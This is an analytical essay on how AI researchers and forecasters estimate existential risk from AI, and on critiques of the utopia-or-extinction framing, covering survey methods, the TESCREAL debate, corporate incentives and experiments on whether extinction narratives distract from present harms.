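Some polls ask people to choose one answer instead of giving probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Of those, 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The last figure is close to the 9% mean probability from 2023, but it is a share of people. A researcher who saw a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of a good outcome might well have chosen "fairly good".

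### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers may be poor forecasters, while superforecasters, people who have predicted political and economic events unusually accurately, may know little about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated how likely disasters were, read one another's arguments and could revise their estimates.

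IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes a tournament figure of about 3%, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was about 0.4%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, so the two groups probably didn't disagree merely because one had missed the other's arguments.

Forecasters can consider extinction unlikely and still expect AI to become very capable. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, so the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. The participants and questions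 differed from those of 2022, but the results fit the view that AI can become very capable without killing everyone.

The experts on the institute's regular panel also disagree widely. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it no more than 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which cites these figures, adds that the median panellist expected AI's effects on society by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". That would be an enormous change, but closer to the effect of electricity than to utopia or extinction.

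People can easily confuse the share of experts who hold a view with the probability that it is true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had developed most like a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a reader objected. Panellists would also have answered 23% if they were sure that progress would look ambiguous in 2030 and that about a quarter of their colleagues would call it rapid.

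### How far to trust the numbers

Small differences in wording change the answers a lot. On any natural reading, "extremely bad" covers extinction and comparable disempowerment, so it should be at least as likely as they are. But researchers gave it a mean probability of 9%, and gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% when asked only about those. One likely reason is that people who are unsure spread their probability evenly over the options they see, which moves their answers towards 20% for each of five options and towards 50% for a yes-or-no question.

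The control question has a similar problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, yet it had the higher mean estimate. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

In the most extreme case, the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. In its *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and doubts that someone who meant one in a million would write 5% when they could write 0% or 1%. Surveyed researchers who had thought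 a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, which is some evidence that 5% isn't just a careless way of saying "almost never".

The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at an event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

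AI Impacts' surveys could have a milder form of the same bias, because most of the people they invite don't reply. If 38% of the 15% who took part in 2023 gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Several checks make a large error unlikely:

- The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" and said nothing about risk.
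- About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so the questions about extinction didn't drive many people away.
- Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate. Women also expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. The fourth survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

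O'Donovan (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that their views are more "normal" than public debate suggests. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though the response rate was 4%. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos. In the fourth survey, 83% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

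The surveys' categories are vague. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" was for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people were left. That difference may explain part of the gap between its figures and the surveys'.

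*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A result counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Most catastrophes that meet this definition would fall between utopia and extinction.

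Nobody has a track record of predicting events like human extinction. We can check a weather forecaster's 5% predictions by seeing whether it rains on about one in twenty of those days, but extinction can happen only once. Forecasts about the near future offer a partial check. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI did reach that level by then, so both groups underestimated its progress, superforecasters more than experts. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

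### What the middle categories imply

Many researchers evidently give outcomes between the extremes far more than the 10% that someone who accepts the utopia-or-extinction claim might give them. In 2016, at least half of researchers gave "extremely good" a probability of 20% or less, and in 2023 only about one in ten gave "extremely bad" 25% or more. If both results were true of the same group, at least 40% of its members would have given the three middle categories a combined probability of more than 55%.

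These probabilities are good evidence of what researchers believe but weaker evidence that a middle outcome will happen. A person with no idea what to expect might give each category 20%, which would put 60% in the middle because three of AI Impacts' five categories are there. The low number for "extremely bad" is harder to explain this way, since it is well below 20%.

The question could make the middle look too small, because respondents had to assume that machines would surpass people at every task. That assumption leaves out futures in which AI never gets that far, including many versions of the normal-technology view. The middle could also look too large, since respondents asked about "the long run" may have pictured the next fifty years, and a middle world could turn into something else after that. The answers also don't test Dichotomy, because a future that researchers call extremely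 good might be worth very little compared with the best one possible.

The claim might also be nearly true of superintelligence but not of machines that only surpass human workers. In 2023 the median respondent saw a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. A researcher who agrees, and who gives the three middle categories 55%, could still believe that a vastly superhuman AI leads to one of the extremes three times out of four. If every future without such an AI falls in the middle categories, those futures account for 40 of the 55 percentage points, which leaves 15 for the 60% of futures that contain one. Asking researchers for all five probabilities twice, once assuming that such an AI exists and once assuming that it doesn't, would show how many of them hold this view.

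## Whether the utopia-or-extinction framing distorts the debate

Many AI researchers expect an outcome between utopia and extinction, but public arguments about AI often mention only those two. People use this framing to raise money, win votes and persuade others to act. Those motives are a good reason to check their claims, but people with such motives can still be right, so checking requires evidence about AI itself.

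### The comparison with religious end times

Many religions tell of a day when the world will end, the wicked will perish and the faithful will enter paradise. Critics see the same story in talk of a technological singularity, a moment when accelerating progress transforms human life beyond recognition. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calls this vision eschatological (concerned with the end of the world) and repeats the joke that it is "the rapture of the geeks". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public discussion of risk, cites critics in the Washington Post who thought claims about extinction from AI "sound closer to a religion than research".

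A prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but measurements in the 1960s convinced most of them.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how people hold the belief. Someone who longs for salvation or expects damnation may overlook evidence for a less extreme outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky once expected the singularity to bring paradise, but in the early 2000s he came to fear that it could destroy humanity. His change of mind on such a central point suggests he didn't hold a fixed dogma, but he still moved from one extreme to the other.

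Grba also doubts that technology companies would give up their privileges for everyone's benefit. This is a stronger objection to the promise of utopia than its likeness to religion, because it concerns what the owners of AI would do.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to promote longtermism, trace the framing to seven overlapping movements. The initials spell TESCREAL:

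- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- **Extropianism:** an early organised form of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism:** a form of transhumanism that centres on the singularity.
- **Cosmism:** humanity should settle space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
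- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism:** effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, about her 2024 paper with Torres, traces the drive to build human-level AI to the eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" humanity by influencing who had children. Gebru and Torres say that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those who pursue such AI, and accuse these people of using talk of safety to avoid accountability.

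Torres explains the connection in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a discussion with Gebru. Early eugenicists wanted better humans, and some asked why they shouldn't go further and create a superior species. Genetic engineering and computing later offered faster methods than selective breeding. The movements are also linked by individuals such as Nick Bostrom, who took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists.

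Torres thinks that "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it faster, hope for the same utopia of digital minds, immortality and space colonization. They disagree mainly about how likely it is. If so, their debate leaves out people who want neither extinction nor that utopia.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as if they shared all their beliefs. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres also calls the bundle a "secular religion". Brennan replies that atheists have sought purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing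 sinister in that.

A belief's origin doesn't decide its truth. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were committed eugenicists, but the statistics of correlation they developed are valid regardless. Origins do affect how much weight to give to agreement, because a hundred people who learned an argument from the same friends and books provide less evidence than a hundred who reached it separately. The history Gebru and Torres describe is therefore a reason to give less weight to the number of believers and to examine the argument itself more closely.

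### What companies gain

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature argued that doomsday talk encourages investment, fuels a race between nations and lets technology executives dominate discussions of regulation.

AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation based in Berlin, similarly explains in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss because it doesn't threaten next year's profits. The profits are safe if AI stays under control, and they won't matter if it doesn't. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, could cost the company money immediately.

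In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Warnings of extinction also strengthen the case for regulating AI companies.

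Many people outside the companies share the concern. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Academics, politicians and members of civil society signed it, as did executives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google that year largely to criticise such companies freely. But the charge of self-interest can apply to both sides. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply by Swoboda and colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

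### Whether present harms lose out

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously. Loi and colleagues object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, making guesses look like exact measurements, and presenting extinction as a politically neutral concern.

Loi and colleagues mainly object to judging projects by the expected number of future lives they save. Suppose the future could contain 10 million billion people, and a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. The project then saves ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. No hospital could save that many, and the calculation doesn't count violated rights at all. Loi and colleagues conclude that people who reason this way can't treat present harms as comparably important. They also think such calculations favour short, simple chains of events. Abuses of human rights could weaken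 democracies until they were unable to cooperate against a global threat, but that is harder to model than a rogue machine.

Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders split their money between present and future people. The easiest opportunities in any one field run out, so even someone who cares mostly about the distant future may find that their next donation does more good buying malaria nets. This describes how funders behave, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a funder who could do more good by reducing extinction risk would still have a reason to stop buying nets.

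As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's forums on AI. This shows that people worried about extinction gained access to lawmakers. To show that their concern drew attention away from other problems, one would also need to know how the money and time would otherwise have been spent. One of the nine forums dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

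Governments have continued to act on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. A year later he signed a narrower law on those risks. Lawmakers can evidently address both present harms and catastrophic risks, although nobody knows what they would have done without the warnings about extinction.

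Experts' worries are also spread widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. The five-year limit favours nearer dangers, so the results are weak evidence of how these experts would rank extinction over a century.

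Balancing future and present risks may not be enough, because a debate that covers present harms can still consider mainly those that rich countries notice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the utopian and dystopian stories nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in poorer countries. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced even before large language models.

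### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in Study 1 then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in Study 2 rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter. Those in Study 3 gave all three ratings.

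If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference in points.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold. Study 3, which was larger, didn't reproduce that fall. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 0.2 points.

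The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Even so, participants in every group of Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

A commentator in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes these results to show that the distraction claim is false, but they support a narrower conclusion. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The experiments also measured the effect of a single brief exposure, not years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the results as evidence against simple distraction in individuals but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention unsettled.

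The framing may also be a poor way to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning groups, so they know the practical problem well but also have a strategy to promote.

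### Visions of AI and the rules they favour

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos to look for effects on policy. They examined what future each describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives to science, and how much power to change course it attributes to people.

| Text | Expected future | Who should lead | Favoured rules |
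|---|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Extinction unless governments intervene | Governments acting together | A worldwide "off switch" or strict limits |
| Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Abundance through growth | Entrepreneurs and markets | As little regulation as possible |
| DAIR's *Research Philosophy* | Deeper inequality unless communities gain power | People whom the technology affects | Accountability and a right to refuse harmful systems |

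Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each recommends. They argue that this makes modest or experimental policies harder to consider. They would prefer that regulators monitor what AI systems do in practice and adjust the rules.

The comparison shows clearly how a forecast supports a rule. But Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each camp, and people write manifestos to sound decisive. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use "determinism" very broadly. DAIR says that people can reshape or reject technology, and a warning about what will happen if nobody acts is compatible with human choice.

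Causation could also run the other way. Someone who already dislikes regulation may adopt a hopeful vision because it justifies that dislike. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policy, such as President Biden's 2023 order, which used the amount of computing power as a trigger for regulation. They admit they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

### When huge stakes seem to justify anything

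In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres warns that people who expect a near-infinite utopia could justify almost any means of protecting it. In a hypothetical example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, the CIA tells the American president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where this person is, so the president considers killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

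Germany has about 84 million people. The table shows how many lives the president would save on average by removing the threat, depending on whose lives count.

| People who would die or never exist | Average number saved |
|---|---|
| 8 billion, roughly everyone alive today | 8,000 |
| 84 trillion, including future people | 84 million |
| 10 million billion, including future people | 10 billion |

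A president would reject the attack at once if counting only living people, but might order it if counting enough future people as well. Häggström offered the example as a warning against taking such calculations literally.

The calculation also leaves out the dangers of the attack itself. If bombing Germany created a one-in-100,000 chance of a war that ended humanity, it would add ten times as much risk as it removed. Someone who believes killing innocent people is always wrong would reject the attack regardless of the calculation.

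Torres sees a real example of this reasoning in Yudkowsky's proposal for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky reasoned that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while AI would not. Torres also describes leaked notes from a 2022 AI safety workshop in which someone suggested killing AI researchers, though Torres says it isn't clear how serious the participants were. Yudkowsky has denied ever calling for individual terrorism.

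Brennan replies that governments have weighed other dangers against the risk of nuclear war since 1945. When NATO countries helped Ukraine resist Russia, for example, they accepted some of that risk. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, but Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce one without threatening force. These are good replies about treaties, which governments can debate openly and refuse to sign, but they are weaker against the worry that a lone fanatic might act without consulting anyone.

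Brennan says many effective altruists deliberately stop before the strangest conclusions. They call this "getting off the crazy train". Human reasoning is unreliable, so a person who concludes that genocide is justified has probably made a mistake. Brennan admits few can explain why they stop at one point rather than another.

### Whether the framing is itself a case of the extremising claim

Häggström's president starts from the widely accepted principle that it is better to save more lives. At ordinary scales, this principle supports vaccines and ambulances. Once the president expects technology to create an enormous future population, it seems to support destroying a country, even though nobody has that technology yet.

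But the large numbers don't require spectacular technology. If ten billion people were born every century, the total would reach 84 trillion in 840,000 years, without anyone leaving Earth. The extreme conclusion depends more on adding up future lives and placing no limit on what the president may do to save them than on technology.

Doomers and accelerationists are also an awkward example because the extremising claim is about people whose ideal worlds grow further apart, while on Torres's account these two groups want much the same world. Their disagreement about the odds of utopia or extinction is enough to lead them to give opposite advice.

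Suppose two people want as few deaths as possible. One thinks there is a 5% chance that superintelligence will kill all eight billion people, and the other thinks the chance is 60%. Both think a ten-year delay would halve the danger. They also think superintelligence would end all death if it didn't kill everyone, so roughly 60 million people whom it could have saved would die in each year of delay.

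| Chance of extinction if built now | Expected deaths if built now | Expected deaths with a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 800 million |
| 60% | 4.8 billion | 3 billion |

The first person wants to build immediately and the second wants to wait. Each believes the other's policy would kill hundreds of millions of people or more, even though their values are identical.

The promise of utopia contributes to this conflict as much as the fear of extinction does. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of ordinary deaths, the delay would cause 60 million deaths instead of 600 million. For the person who fears a 5% chance of extinction, waiting would then mean 260 million expected deaths and building now would mean 400 million, so both people would choose to wait.
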